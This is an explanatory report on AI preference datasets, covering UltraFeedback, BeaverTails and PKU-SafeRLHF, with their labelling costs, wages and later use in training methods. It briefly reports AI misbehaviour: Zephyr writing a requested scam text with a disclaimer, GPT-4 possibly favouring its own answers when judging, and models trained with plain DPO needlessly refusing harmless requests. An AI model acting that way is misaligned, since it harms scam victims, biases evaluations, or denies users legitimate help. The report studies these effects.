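This objection applies less to tests with fixed answers, where PPO made little difference. UltraLM's average across nine question-answering datasets rose from 63.3% to 64.3%. Cui and colleagues conclude that preference training makes answers more appealing but has little effect on a model's knowledge or abilities. UltraLM still trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo in mathematics and coding, which the team attributes to the underlying model and to UltraFeedback containing too little mathematics and coding data.

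### Copying judgement instead of text

Distillation usually means training a smaller model to reproduce a stronger model's text, but training on UltraFeedback mainly teaches a model GPT-4's judgement of answers. GPT-4's scores become preference pairs, from which the model learns which kinds of answer GPT-4 would rate highly. For this reason, Liu, Liu and Cohan describe training on UltraFeedback as distillation rather than learning directly from human feedback.

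GPT-4's own text appears in the preference pairs only where it was one of the four models that answered the prompt. Stanford's catalogue entry for Cui and colleagues' dataset shows that an average model answered about 24% of the prompts, as expected when four models are drawn from 17. At that rate, GPT-4 would have written about 15,000 answers, or 6% of the total. Its share of the chosen answers is probably higher, because OpenAI's models had the best average scores on all four aspects. If GPT-4's answer always ranked first, it would be the chosen answer for nearly a quarter of the prompts in the binarized version. Because GPT-4 scored its own answers, a preference for its own style could have raised their scores.

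The critiques copy GPT-4 more directly, since it wrote all of them. Cui and colleagues trained a second model, UltraCM, to write similar critiques. GPT-4 rated UltraCM's critiques 5.92 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.17 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 5.41 for the best of the other open models. In one example, another chatbot counted a hotel stay from 5 p.m. to 10 a.m. as 13 hours and got the wrong price. UltraCM pointed out that the stay lasted 17 hours but gave the answer 6 out of 10, which was too high for a wrong price.

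Training on a strong model's preferences may not be the best way to use it. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) compared this with training on the model's answers, using the same prompts, in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. In one version, they trained open models on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts, then applied DPO to the rest with GPT-4's preferences. In the other, they trained the models on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts and used no preferences.

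GPT-4's feedback improved most models by more than 10 points over training on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But training on GPT-4's answers worked as well or better for every model. Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI feedback mostly made up for weak training text. They add that a strong model may need more computation to compare answers than to write one, because it has to read them all first. People usually find comparing easier than writing, so the result does not apply to human feedback.

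This finding is relevant to UltraLM, which was trained on UltraChat, a collection of ChatGPT text, before it received GPT-4's feedback. Some of its improvement may therefore come from replacing a weaker teacher with a stronger one. The Tsinghua group could have asked GPT-4 for 63,967 answers instead of about 1.3 million scores and critiques. It would then have had a good set of examples, but no reward model and no record of what makes one answer worse than another. OpenAI's terms would have been an issue either way.

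## What human labels and GPT-4 labels cost

The people who labelled BeaverTails probably earned between $170,000 and $220,000 in total. GPT-4's scores and critiques for UltraFeedback probably cost the Tsinghua group about $25,000. Both figures are estimates, since the papers give hourly wages and text lengths but no totals.

### Wages at Peking University

Ji and colleagues report an average hourly wage of $7.02 to $9.09 for BeaverTails labellers in June 2023, when Beijing's minimum was $3.55, and $8.02 to $9.07 for PKU-SafeRLHF labellers a year later, when the minimum was $3.69. Both groups of labellers worked eight hours a day from Monday to Friday, so a BeaverTails labeller earned about $281 to $364 a week. The BeaverTails wage figures are second-hand, because a contractor, AIJet Data, managed the labellers and the researchers did not deal with them directly. The BeaverTails paper doesn't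 specify whether the labellers lived in Beijing.

The researchers and AIJet were in almost daily contact during April and May 2023, which had 43 weekdays. If all 70 labellers worked throughout, the sum is:

70 people × 8 hours × 43 days = 24,080 hours

24,080 hours × $7.02 = $169,000

24,080 hours × $9.09 = $219,000

The length of the project is the least certain part of this estimate. Public holidays or a slow start would lower the total, while each extra month of 22 working days would add $86,000 to $112,000. The university paid more than the wages, since AIJet also had to pay inspectors and managers.

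The hours seem plausible. They average 4.3 minutes for each of the 333,963 safety labels, including time spent on rankings, and each label involves 14 yes-or-no questions about an exchange of roughly 75 words. The cost works out to 51 to 66 cents per labelled answer.

The PKU-SafeRLHF paper gives no dates, so the total wages can only be estimated. At the reported wages, 28 labellers would have cost about $1,800 to $2,030 a day. At the BeaverTails pace, they would have needed 85 working days to label 265,000 answers, for total wages of $153,000 to $173,000. GPT-4's suggestions may have sped up the work, while grading severity may have slowed it. The estimate excludes pay for the team's eight quality checkers and the cost of using GPT-4.

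### The GPT-4 bill at Tsinghua

In 2023, the standard version of GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens sent and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens returned, according to OpenAI's *Language models* price page. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) reports a bill that matches those prices, $122.08 for about 2.5 million tokens sent and 0.78 million returned. The bill is from September 2023, the month before UltraFeedback's release.

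Cui and colleagues report that UltraFeedback's prompts average 185.1 tokens, its answers 305.3 and its critiques 143.1. They don't report the length of the instructions, but the example instructions for critiques in their paper are about 185 words, or 250 tokens. The estimate below assumes 300 tokens of instructions for each rating request, and 60 tokens for each score and its rationale.

| | Rating request | Critique request |
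|---|---|---|
| Tokens sent | 185.1 + (4 × 305.3) + 300 = 1,706 | 185.1 + 305.3 + 250 = 740 |
| Tokens returned | 4 × 60 = 240 | 143 |
| Cost of one request | 5.12 + 1.44 = 6.56 cents | 2.22 + 0.86 = 3.08 cents |
| Number of requests | 255,868 | 255,864 |
| Total | $16,800 | $7,900 |

The two totals add up to $24,700. This would be about $20,400 without the instructions, or about $30,000 if each rating request included 1,000 tokens of instructions. Trial runs and failed requests would add to the total. GPT-4 also wrote roughly 15,000 of the answers, for about $360. The estimate excludes the cost of the computers that ran the open models.

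*Batched Prompting for Efficient GPT-4 Annotation* (2025), a HackerNoon article, describes another project's plan to have GPT-4 judge all the answers to a prompt in one request. The article puts the cost at $34,000 for 600,000 prompts, or 5.7 cents each. As a rough check, this is close to the 6.56 cents estimated here for a rating request.

Sharma and colleagues' results support training on GPT-4's own answers instead. At 2023 prices, GPT-4 could have answered all 63,967 prompts for about $1,500, a sixteenth of what the feedback cost.

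### Prices per label elsewhere

Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* compares the cost of human and GPT-4 labels for choosing between two summaries. Each request sent 830 tokens and returned 61. The researchers allowed for two requests per pair, with the summaries in opposite orders, to offset any preference for the first one:

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057

The estimate for human labels uses the list price of Google Cloud's annotation service, about $0.11 per 50 words. A post and its two summaries averaged 304 words, which gives $0.67 per comparison, more than ten times the price of GPT-4. The human figure is the price charged to the customer rather than the worker's pay. Neither figure includes the cost of setting up the work.

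*HRLAIF* (2024), a study of AI feedback in Chinese and English, paid three people a total of 6.3 yuan to judge each pair of answers, which is about 88 US cents, or 29 cents per judgement. GPT-3.5 could label nine answers to a prompt for 0.32 yuan. Nine answers form 36 pairs, so human labels would have cost 227 yuan at the stated rate, although the paper gives about 150 yuan. Either figure is several hundred times the cost of using GPT-3.5.

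Western crowdwork prices vary with the task. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), 1,200 labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk cost $572 including pilot studies, or 48 cents each. *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (2024) estimates that having people label 3,598 items once costs $389, compared with $24 to $51 for GPT-4. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people labelled 5,000 TikTok comments for $416.

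| Source | What one label covers | Cost with a person | Cost with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (estimate) | Safety of one answer, and its share of two rankings | $0.51–0.66 | – |
| UltraFeedback (estimate) | Four scores and a critique for one answer | – | $0.10 (GPT-4) |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | Choice between two summaries | $0.67 | $0.06 (GPT-4) |
| *HRLAIF* | Choice between two answers | $0.29 | $0.001 (GPT-3.5) |
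| *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* | Check of one statement against a text | $0.48 | – |
| *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* | Label for one item | $0.11 | $0.007–0.014 (GPT-4) |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | Label for one comment | $0.08 | $0.001 (GPT-5.2) |

These tasks differ too much for an exact ranking, but BeaverTails was not unusually cheap per label. Its price reflects the fact that its labellers did more work on each answer than someone who sorts short comments.

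Labels usually cost far more than the training that uses them. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites a price of $0.50 to $1.00 per human-labelled example. The researchers could train an eight-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on a processor that rented for $1.75 an hour. Labelling those examples at $0.50 each would cost $5,000.

Meta did not publish what it paid for the 1,418,091 comparisons behind Llama 2. At Google's 67 cents each, they would have cost about $950,000. Meta probably paid more, because its annotators also wrote the prompts and worked on longer conversations. If each comparison took ten minutes and the annotators earned $15 an hour, wages alone would have come to about $3.5 million. Even $950,000 is more than four times the estimated BeaverTails wage bill.

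### What the cheaper labels are worth

Labels from a very cheap judge can make the trained model worse. In *HRLAIF*, human evaluators found only 58.6% of GPT-3.5's choices correct. On multiple-choice questions the figure was 48.1%, no better than guessing. Reinforcement learning on these labels lowered the trained model's average score on four tests from 47.26 to 39.42.

The team then had GPT-3.5 check final answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions against known solutions before ranking them. This raised the cost per prompt from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35 and label accuracy from 58.6% to 68.35%. After the same amount of training, the model scored 47.31, almost the same as its starting score, so the check prevented the earlier drop in score. With longer training, scores fell under both methods.

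With a stronger judge, the gap between human and AI labels is smaller. For *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Google tested how often reward models trained on each kind of label matched human choices:

| Task | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Helpful conversation | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Harmless conversation | 72.1% | 69.7% |

The test favors human labels because the test choices came from the same datasets as the human training labels. Google also found no benefit in paying for both kinds of label. A summarization model trained on the combined labels beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

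In 2023, $25,000 could buy about 340,000 preference pairs from GPT-4 or, at Google's price, roughly 37,000 comparisons from people, a dataset about the size of HelpSteer3. Tsinghua's choice of GPT-4 made sense for broad coverage of everyday requests, where GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agree with one another. The case for GPT-4 is weaker for safety labels that have to follow a group's own written standard, and Peking University paid people for those.

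### Whether cheap labour explains the datasets

Cheap labour is an obvious explanation for large Chinese datasets, but the evidence for it here is thin. UltraFeedback used no paid labellers at all. At Peking University, the wages were lower than good Western rates, but not dramatically so:

| Work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
| BeaverTails, 2023 | $7.02–9.09 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 2024 | $8.02–9.07 |
| US federal minimum wage | $7.25 |
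| "Good rate" on Prolific, a British platform for research participants | £9 (about $12) |
| MTurk rate in a 2024 study of tweets | $15 |

The financial-data study used the US minimum wage to estimate MTurk costs. The Prolific rate comes from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, and the $15 rate from *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024), which describes another team's work. The details in that description are not quite consistent, since six tasks a minute at 6 to 7 cents each would pay more than $21 an hour. These are also rates that researchers chose to offer. Crowdworkers earn less per hour when unpaid time spent looking for tasks is included, whereas AIJet's labellers worked full-time.

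At Prolific's rate, the same 24,080 hours would have cost about $289,000. Peking University therefore saved roughly $70,000 to $120,000 by paying lower wages, which is less than half of that cost.

The more important advantage was probably a stable team. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* needed about five rounds of labelling and review on MTurk to get 1,200 acceptable labels, and each rejected item went back into the pool. Peking University's researchers rejected the first two weeks of work, and the labels improved gradually over two months as the researchers revised the task and AIJet trained its workers. Anonymous workers who can leave at any time have little reason to stay through that much rejection and retraining. If all 70 workers had already started, the two rejected weeks came to 5,600 hours and $39,000 to $51,000 in wages.

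Such teams also exist outside China. Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches for months, and large American laboratories routinely hire contractors. But few university groups anywhere can assign dozens of college-educated people to work full-time on one dataset.

### The Chinese labelling industry

AIJet's labellers had already labelled text for commercial machine learning, and the 28 people who worked on PKU-SafeRLHF had done similar work for major commercial language models. A university group could therefore hire a trained team from the same market that companies used.

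The Chinese government has since set out to expand that market. In May 2024, the National Data Administration, the agency responsible for data policy, named seven cities as sites for national data-annotation bases: Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong. In January 2025, it issued a plan for the industry with the National Development and Reform Commission and two ministries, setting a target of more than 20% average annual growth through 2027.

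A national standard on the security of data annotation for generative AI, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect in November 2025. It covers labelling tools, written rules, staff and checks on finished work. Two years earlier, researchers at Peking University had worked out their own versions of most of these.

This support came too late to explain the best-known datasets. BeaverTails and UltraFeedback came out in 2023, and PKU-SafeRLHF version 1.0 came out only weeks after the government named the seven cities. The policies may help later projects, especially those that need many human labels.

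The Peking University wages are a poor guide to pay across the industry. The team deliberately paid above the market rate for well-qualified people. Some of the new bases are in much poorer cities than Beijing, and much of the industry's work, such as drawing boxes around objects in photographs, requires less education.

### Cheaper judges

The price of AI feedback fell by about 90% within roughly a year of UltraFeedback's release. By the estimate above, the project sent GPT-4 about 626 million tokens and received 98 million back. The table applies later prices to the same amount of text.

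| Model and date | Price per million tokens sent / returned | Estimated cost of UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | $30 / $60 | $24,700 |
| GPT-4, mid-2024 | $10 / $30 | $9,200 |
| GPT-4o, late 2024 | $2.50 / $10 | $2,500 |

The 2024 prices come from *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* and *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024). The first paper's price is probably for a newer version of GPT-4, since OpenAI's *GPT-4* page still listed the original at its 2023 price in May 2026. The same page lists the smaller GPT-4o mini at $0.15 per million tokens sent. At that rate, sending all of UltraFeedback's text would cost $94, compared with $18,800 at GPT-4's 2023 price.

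Human labels have not become cheaper in the same way, so some researchers have tried to use fewer of them. In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, people label 15% of the data, and the reward model then learns from its own judgements on the rest. The paper puts the average cost at about 10 cents per example, compared with 67 cents when people label everything.

By 2026 the difference in price was even larger. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, labelling 25,974 comments with GPT-5.2 cost $28, while 3,800 human labels cost $316, about 77 times as much per label. The team also ran Qwen3.5, an open model from Alibaba, on their own processors, which avoids a charge for each request.

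Prices this low make it practical to ask several models for each judgement, as COIG-P did with eight, or to relabel a dataset when a better judge appears. Relabelling the 99,734 distinct answers in BeaverTails for safety would cost about $110 at GPT-5.2's price per comment, or about $1,100 if the long labelling guide made each request ten times as expensive.

Human checking is now the main expense. At the BeaverTails rate of 51 to 66 cents per answer, having people review just 2% of UltraFeedback's answers would cost $2,600 to $3,400, more than it would cost to label all of them with GPT-4o.

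## How other groups have used the datasets

UltraFeedback became widely known through Zephyr-7B, a small chat model that Hugging Face released in October 2023, the same month as the dataset. Many developers have since switched from training on its labels to reusing its prompts with new answers and judges. Other groups use the Peking University datasets mainly for safety research. No developer of the most capable models appears to have disclosed training on any of the three datasets.

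### Zephyr and the binarized version

Hugging Face, which runs the site where most open models and datasets are published, trained Mistral 7B, a model from the French company Mistral, in two steps (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023, *Zephyr*). The team first trained it on about 200,000 UltraChat conversations, after correcting faulty capitalization and removing replies that opened with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences". An earlier version of the model had used such phrases even when someone asked how to clean a car.

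They then made a binarized version of UltraFeedback and trained on it with DPO. They paired the best answer with a random one instead of the worst because they expected random picks to give more variety and harder comparisons.

Each training run took two to four hours on 16 processors, which would cost $56 to $112 at the rental price of $1.75 per processor-hour given in *Balancing the Budget*. Hugging Face paid nothing for the GPT-4 labels, which had cost the Tsinghua group roughly $25,000.

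| Model | Parameters | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7 billion | 7.34 | 90.6% |
| Mistral's own chat version | 7 billion | 6.84 | – |
| Llama 2 chat | 70 billion | 6.86 | 92.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not public | 7.94 | 89.4% |
| GPT-4 | not public | 8.99 | 95.3% |

In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers to two-part questions from 1 to 10. In 2023, it was remarkable for a model as small as Zephyr to match a Meta model ten times its size, trained on more than a million human comparisons. However, Zephyr was much weaker at mathematics and coding. GPT-4 also supplied the training labels and then judged both tests, and Tunstall and colleagues warn that it favors models trained on its own output.

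They also tested how much the preference pairs contributed. Trained on UltraChat alone, the model scored 6.64 on MT-Bench. One pass of DPO raised this to 7.00, while one pass of ordinary training on the top-rated UltraFeedback answers lowered it to 6.19, so the rejected answers carried useful information. Sharma and colleagues did well by training on GPT-4's answers, which is consistent with this result because UltraFeedback's top-rated answers come from a mixture of models. On AlpacaEval, one pass of DPO made almost no difference.

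Tunstall and colleagues did not address safety in their work on Zephyr. When they asked the model for a scam text message, it wrote one and added a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes.

Hugging Face published the model with its training code and the prepared pairs, so another team could repeat the work in an afternoon and change one part of it. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the binarized version as widely used for DPO-style training.

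### Later models and training methods

Within weeks of Zephyr, Argilla released Notus-7B, which repeated Zephyr's DPO step with Argilla's own binarized version of the dataset. The Allen Institute for AI then used Zephyr's recipe for its Tulu 2 models, according to Liu and colleagues, who also used the recipe in their 2024 study of DPO.

Zephyr and Tulu 2 both set β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, to 0.1. One study found that this widely copied value was too high. Lowering β to 0.01 raised a Mistral model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.0% to 16.3%. Tulu 2 did best at 0.02, and its output broke down at 0.005.

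They also found that at 0.1, the trained Mistral model gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one in only 49.5% of held-out pairs. This can happen because DPO measures changes in probability. For example, if training raises the chosen answer from 1% to 2% and lowers the rejected one from 8% to 4%, that counts as a success under DPO, but the model is still twice as likely to write the rejected answer.

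*SimPO* (2024) introduced a method that scores each answer by the probability the model gives it, with no comparison to the starting model:

penalty = −log sigmoid((β/|A|)·log p(A) − (β/|B|)·log p(B) − γ)

A is the chosen answer, B is the rejected one, and |A| and |B| are their lengths in tokens. Dividing by length keeps long answers from scoring badly just because they contain more words. The margin γ is the amount by which the chosen answer must outscore the rejected one. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains that the training score now ranks answers in the same order as the length-adjusted probabilities the model uses when it writes.

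SimPO used UltraFeedback in two ways. For models without chat training, it trained first on UltraChat and then on UltraFeedback's existing pairs. The second step raised a Mistral model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 8.4% to 21.5%. For models already trained for chat, it used only the dataset's prompts. Each model wrote several new answers to each prompt, and a small ranking model picked the best and worst to form a new pair. This raised the win rate of Llama 3's chat version from 26.0% to 44.7%. A stronger ranking model improved the results further.

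SimPO's advantage did not carry over to a broader set of tests. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, trained an early version of the Allen Institute's next model on UltraFeedback with several methods and averaged the results across knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, chat and safety:

| Method | Best average score |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 52.9 |
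| DPO | 55.2 |
| PPO | 55.5 |
| DPO with length adjustment | 57.3 |

The team tried six settings for the winning method but only two for SimPO, so the comparison is not quite fair. It still shows that UltraFeedback had become a standard dataset for comparing training methods, regardless of the quality of its labels.

### New answers to old prompts

UltraFeedback's stored answers came from models available in 2023 and have become outdated faster than its prompts. For the final Tulu 3 models, Lambert and colleagues kept the prompts, except for the TruthfulQA questions, which would have contaminated a test, and replaced the answers and ratings. Four models drawn from an updated pool answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers on Cui and colleagues' four aspects. For some prompts, one of the answers came from the model they were about to train.

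Lambert and colleagues got better results from training on new answers and labels for UltraFeedback's prompts than from training on the original dataset. The same was true when they replaced the answers and labels in Nvidia's HelpSteer2. UltraFeedback's prompts account for 41,635 of the 271,409 pairs (15%) in the final mixture for their eight-billion-parameter model. Training that model on the mixture gave a score 1.8 points higher than training it on the original UltraFeedback. For the 70-billion-parameter model, which had its own mixture, the difference was 3.3 points. They suspect that the larger model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than it.

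They also found that training on all the possible pairs in UltraFeedback, about 383,000, worked no better on average than using one pair for each of the 64,000 prompts. A developer who wants more data would therefore do better to collect new prompts. The choice of judge also made little difference. With the same 10,000 prompts and answers, models trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 57.3, compared with 57.2 for labels from the largest version of Meta's open Llama 3.1 and 56.6 for labels from the 70-billion-parameter version.

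Fresh answers do not help every model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared UltraFeedback's stored answers with new ones from the model in training. The same small ranking model labelled both sets, so the judge could not explain any difference. They trained each model with DPO for one or two rounds and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | Llama 3 8B chat model | Zephyr before DPO | Phi-2 |
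|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored answers | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Fresh answers | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored, then stored again | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Stored, then fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Llama 3, which Meta had already put through preference training, improved much more when trained on its own fresh answers than on stored ones. Two rounds of fresh answers took it to 44.5%. Zephyr, which had only had supervised training, at first improved more with the stored answers, but after one round of those, fresh answers helped it more. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, barely improved with either.

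Sun and colleagues explain this as two stages. A model first needs varied examples, such as those from UltraFeedback's 17 models, to learn what people prefer. It then needs good answers close to what it would write itself. The evidence comes from one chat benchmark, but it suggests UltraFeedback's stored answers are still a reasonable starting point for a model with no preference training.

### Choosing which answers to label

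Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, asked which two answers to a prompt are most worth labelling. Their method, which ETH Zurich researchers released in March 2026, works in batches:

1. Thirty open models from 12 families answer each prompt.
2. A reward model predicts a score for every answer and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. A selection rule picks two answers.
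4. A large language model rates both on UltraFeedback's four aspects, and the higher average becomes the chosen answer.
5. The reward model trains on all the pairs so far, which improves its predictions for the next batch.

The team proposed two selection rules, both of which look for a large difference in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap that is still plausible:

gap = (r(A) + b·u(A)) − (r(B) − b·u(B))

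Here r is the predicted score, u its uncertainty and b a constant. Suppose b is 1 and the predictions for four answers are 3.0 ± 0.2, 2.6 ± 1.0, 1.0 ± 0.9 and 0.8 ± 0.3. The first and last have the largest gap between predicted scores, at 2.2, and could differ by as much as 2.7. The second and third could differ by as much as 3.5, so DeltaUCB picks them. The other rule, DRTS, draws a random score for each answer from the reward model's likely range, then picks the answer with the highest score in one draw and the answer with the lowest score in another.

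The table gives gains, in percentage points, for an eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that had not yet received preference training. The first column of gains covers mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and chat after DPO, and the second covers a test of reward models.

| How the pair was chosen | Answers to rate per prompt | Average gain on four tests | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
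| Original UltraFeedback pairs | 4 | 3.7 | 29.5 |
| UltraFeedback's method with new answers | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Two answers at random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best and worst of the 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Large Qwen 3 model against a tiny one | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The first two rows show, surprisingly, that newer answers and a newer judge brought no improvement when the team chose pairs in the old way. This is hard to reconcile with the Tulu 3 result, although Lambert and colleagues also used answers from the model being trained, which may explain some of the difference. The table is also evidence against Hugging Face's decision to pick the rejected answer at random, since the model learned more from clear contrasts than from harder comparisons.

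About half of DRTS's gain comes from the chat test, AlpacaEval 2. Without it, the average gain is 8.3 points, still twice the 4.0 for the original pairs. Pairing a large Qwen model with a tiny one needs no judge and gave the best DPO result. But the data was poor for training reward models and worked less well with other training methods, including SimPO.

With the new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better results than 60,000 pairs chosen by UltraFeedback's method, although reward models needed about 40,000 to match the results of training on a full dataset built without active selection. The rules reduce only the number of labels needed, since 30 models still have to answer every prompt. Labels from a model are now so cheap that needing fewer of them saves little money. At Google's price of 67 cents per human label, 10,000 comparisons would cost $6,700 and 60,000 would cost $40,200. But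 Melikidze and colleagues used a model as the judge throughout, so the advantage with human labellers is unproven.

### Safety research with the Peking University data

The Peking University data is well suited to testing methods that trade helpfulness against safety because it has dual preference labels. In *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that lets users adjust this balance. The prompt includes a weight for each quality, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. During training, the model writes two answers, a separate reward model for each quality selects the better one, and the weights determine how much each selection counts. Another loss term discourages the model from writing the same answer for different weights.

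A team from Beihang University and China Telecom used PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a small version of PKU-SafeRLHF, with 8,000 entries for training and 2,000 for testing. Their method scored 2.70 on a measure of the range of good trade-offs a model can offer, while the best earlier method scored 1.54. As with UltraFeedback, the new method needs only the dataset's prompts, because the model generates the answers and existing reward models score them.

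In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) used the stored answers and labels in PKU-SafeRLHF to train models from eight families with four methods. They tested the models on harmful requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and ordinary tasks. One of the methods, SafeDPO, uses the safety labels to swap the two answers if the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe, and to discard the pair if both are unsafe.

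DPO and SafeDPO made the models much safer, but the models also refused more harmless requests and wrote worse answers. A third method, IPO, avoided most of these problems but added little safety. Cherednichenko and Klypa's method, Suan, concentrates on answer pairs the model still ranks wrongly and limits how far the probability of either answer can move. It made the models almost as safe as DPO did, without the extra refusals. They tuned Suan but left the other methods at their published settings, which could have given Suan an advantage. But when they varied β for Suan, DPO and SafeDPO on a Llama model, Suan still gave more helpful answers and fewer needless refusals than the other two. For developers, the more useful finding may be that plain DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF produces an overcautious model.

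The safety labels also suit content filters, as Ji and colleagues showed when they released BeaverTails, and the dataset is now a common test for filters. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a best F1 score of 87.3 for text moderation. A high F1 score means that a filter catches most harmful items and raises few false alarms. If about 10% of the labels are wrong, as the agreement rates suggest, even a perfect filter would score only around 90, so small differences between the leading filters mean little.

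*Data for: Evol-Preference* (2025) offers an extended version of BeaverTails for supervised training and DPO. Stanford's AIMS Lab has put 39,994 of Ji and colleagues' safety ratings from PKU-SafeRLHF into a database for research on how to measure models. Researchers have also used the unsafe answers to study how further training can undo a model's safety training.

Other groups use the multimodal successors in the same ways for images and video. Wizwand lists filters tested on BeaverTails-V, and the best F1 score for judging answers about images is 84.0, slightly lower than for text.

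### Downloads and citations

Download counts are a poor guide to how many people use the data, because Hugging Face normally counts only the last month's downloads and a single automated process can download a file thousands of times. In May 2024, a Hugging Face listing showed 10,600 downloads for BeaverTails and 10,100 for PKU-SafeRLHF. An undated copy of PKU-Alignment's page, probably from later that year, showed 157,000 for PKU-SafeRLHF, but by March 2026 the dataset's page showed 6,570. Its likes, which accumulate over time, rose from 71 to 98 to 171.

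In its March 2026 edition, Paper Digest, a site that ranks research papers by influence, placed Ji and colleagues' PKU-SafeRLHF paper 11th among those from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. That is high for a dataset paper, but the ranking came out less than a year after the conference.

### Whether frontier developers use them

The groups that have said they used the datasets are mostly universities, non-profits such as the Allen Institute, and companies that publish open models. Microsoft comes closest to an exception, since its 2024 report on the Phi-3 family of small models cites BeaverTails as one of the preference datasets used in their safety training.

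The leading laboratories disclose little about their data, so they may have used these datasets without saying so. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that no post-training data had been released for any of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, the LMSYS voting site. Cherednichenko and Klypa describe the safety methods of proprietary systems as largely undisclosed.

Still, a frontier developer would have little reason to rely on these labels today. The answers come from models far weaker than its own, and it can collect fresh comparisons of its latest model's answers. According to Melikidze and colleagues, even the Allen Institute, which trained Olmo 2 with an UltraFeedback-style process, switched for Olmo 3 to pairing answers from a large and a small model, which required no judge.

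## What dataset papers bring their authors

A dataset can bring a research group a paper at a leading conference, citations from later users and material for its next papers. The groups at Peking University and Tsinghua got all three. They were also fortunate, because a few datasets attract most of the use.

A good method can bring the same rewards, but a better one may replace it, while the people who develop the better method often still need the same data. For example, Cherednichenko and Klypa compared their safety method with earlier ones by training models with each method on PKU-SafeRLHF. The most successful methods are an exception. Many of the groups that trained on UltraFeedback used DPO or a variant, so DPO's inventors also gained from those projects.

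### Venues and prizes

In machine learning, papers at the leading conferences count for at least as much as journal articles. BeaverTails appeared in the Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2023. UltraFeedback appeared at ICML 2024, which has no separate track for datasets. Ji and colleagues published PKU-SafeRLHF as a long paper in the main volume of ACL 2025. It has 13 authors, four more than the version they released in 2024.

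The China Computer Federation puts all three conferences in its top class, A, according to the Shanghai Jiao Tong University page *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*. Many Chinese universities use the federation's list to judge researchers' publications. But the list ranks whole conferences, so a university may still value a datasets-track paper less than a main-track one.

NeurIPS created its datasets track in 2021 for work that often did not fit among papers on algorithms. Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues write in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* that the track's organisers want good datasets to receive "the recognition and scrutiny they deserve". Submissions to the track rose from 987 in 2023 to 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025).

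In 2024 the track accepted 25.3% of submissions, compared with 25.8% in the main track, so it is no longer an easy way into the conference, if it ever was. BeaverTails was accepted in 2023, when the track still had largely its own standards. The organisers found that reviewers tend to score datasets higher than methods, partly because datasets are less often technically wrong. They therefore had senior reviewers rank papers against one another before the final decisions.

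Acceptance of a dataset paper is weak evidence that its labels are good. NeurIPS surveyed 155 reviewers after the 2025 round, and 11% said they had judged the paper without looking directly at the data. Some authors complained that reviewers cared more about new methods than about practical value.

Recent changes to the NeurIPS track favor data for testing models over data for training them. In 2025, 84% of accepted papers introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or other evaluation work. For 2026, the track was renamed "Evaluations and Datasets". Training data is still welcome, but in its call for papers NeurIPS asks authors to explain what role their dataset plays in evaluation. Authors could probably do this for a new dataset like BeaverTails, which researchers already use to test content filters, but it might be harder for one like UltraFeedback.

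NeurIPS now also requires authors to document how they collected the data and what biases it may have, in a form that software can read. Few did so in 2025, when this was only a recommendation. Reviewers will see a warning if the information is missing, according to *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026).

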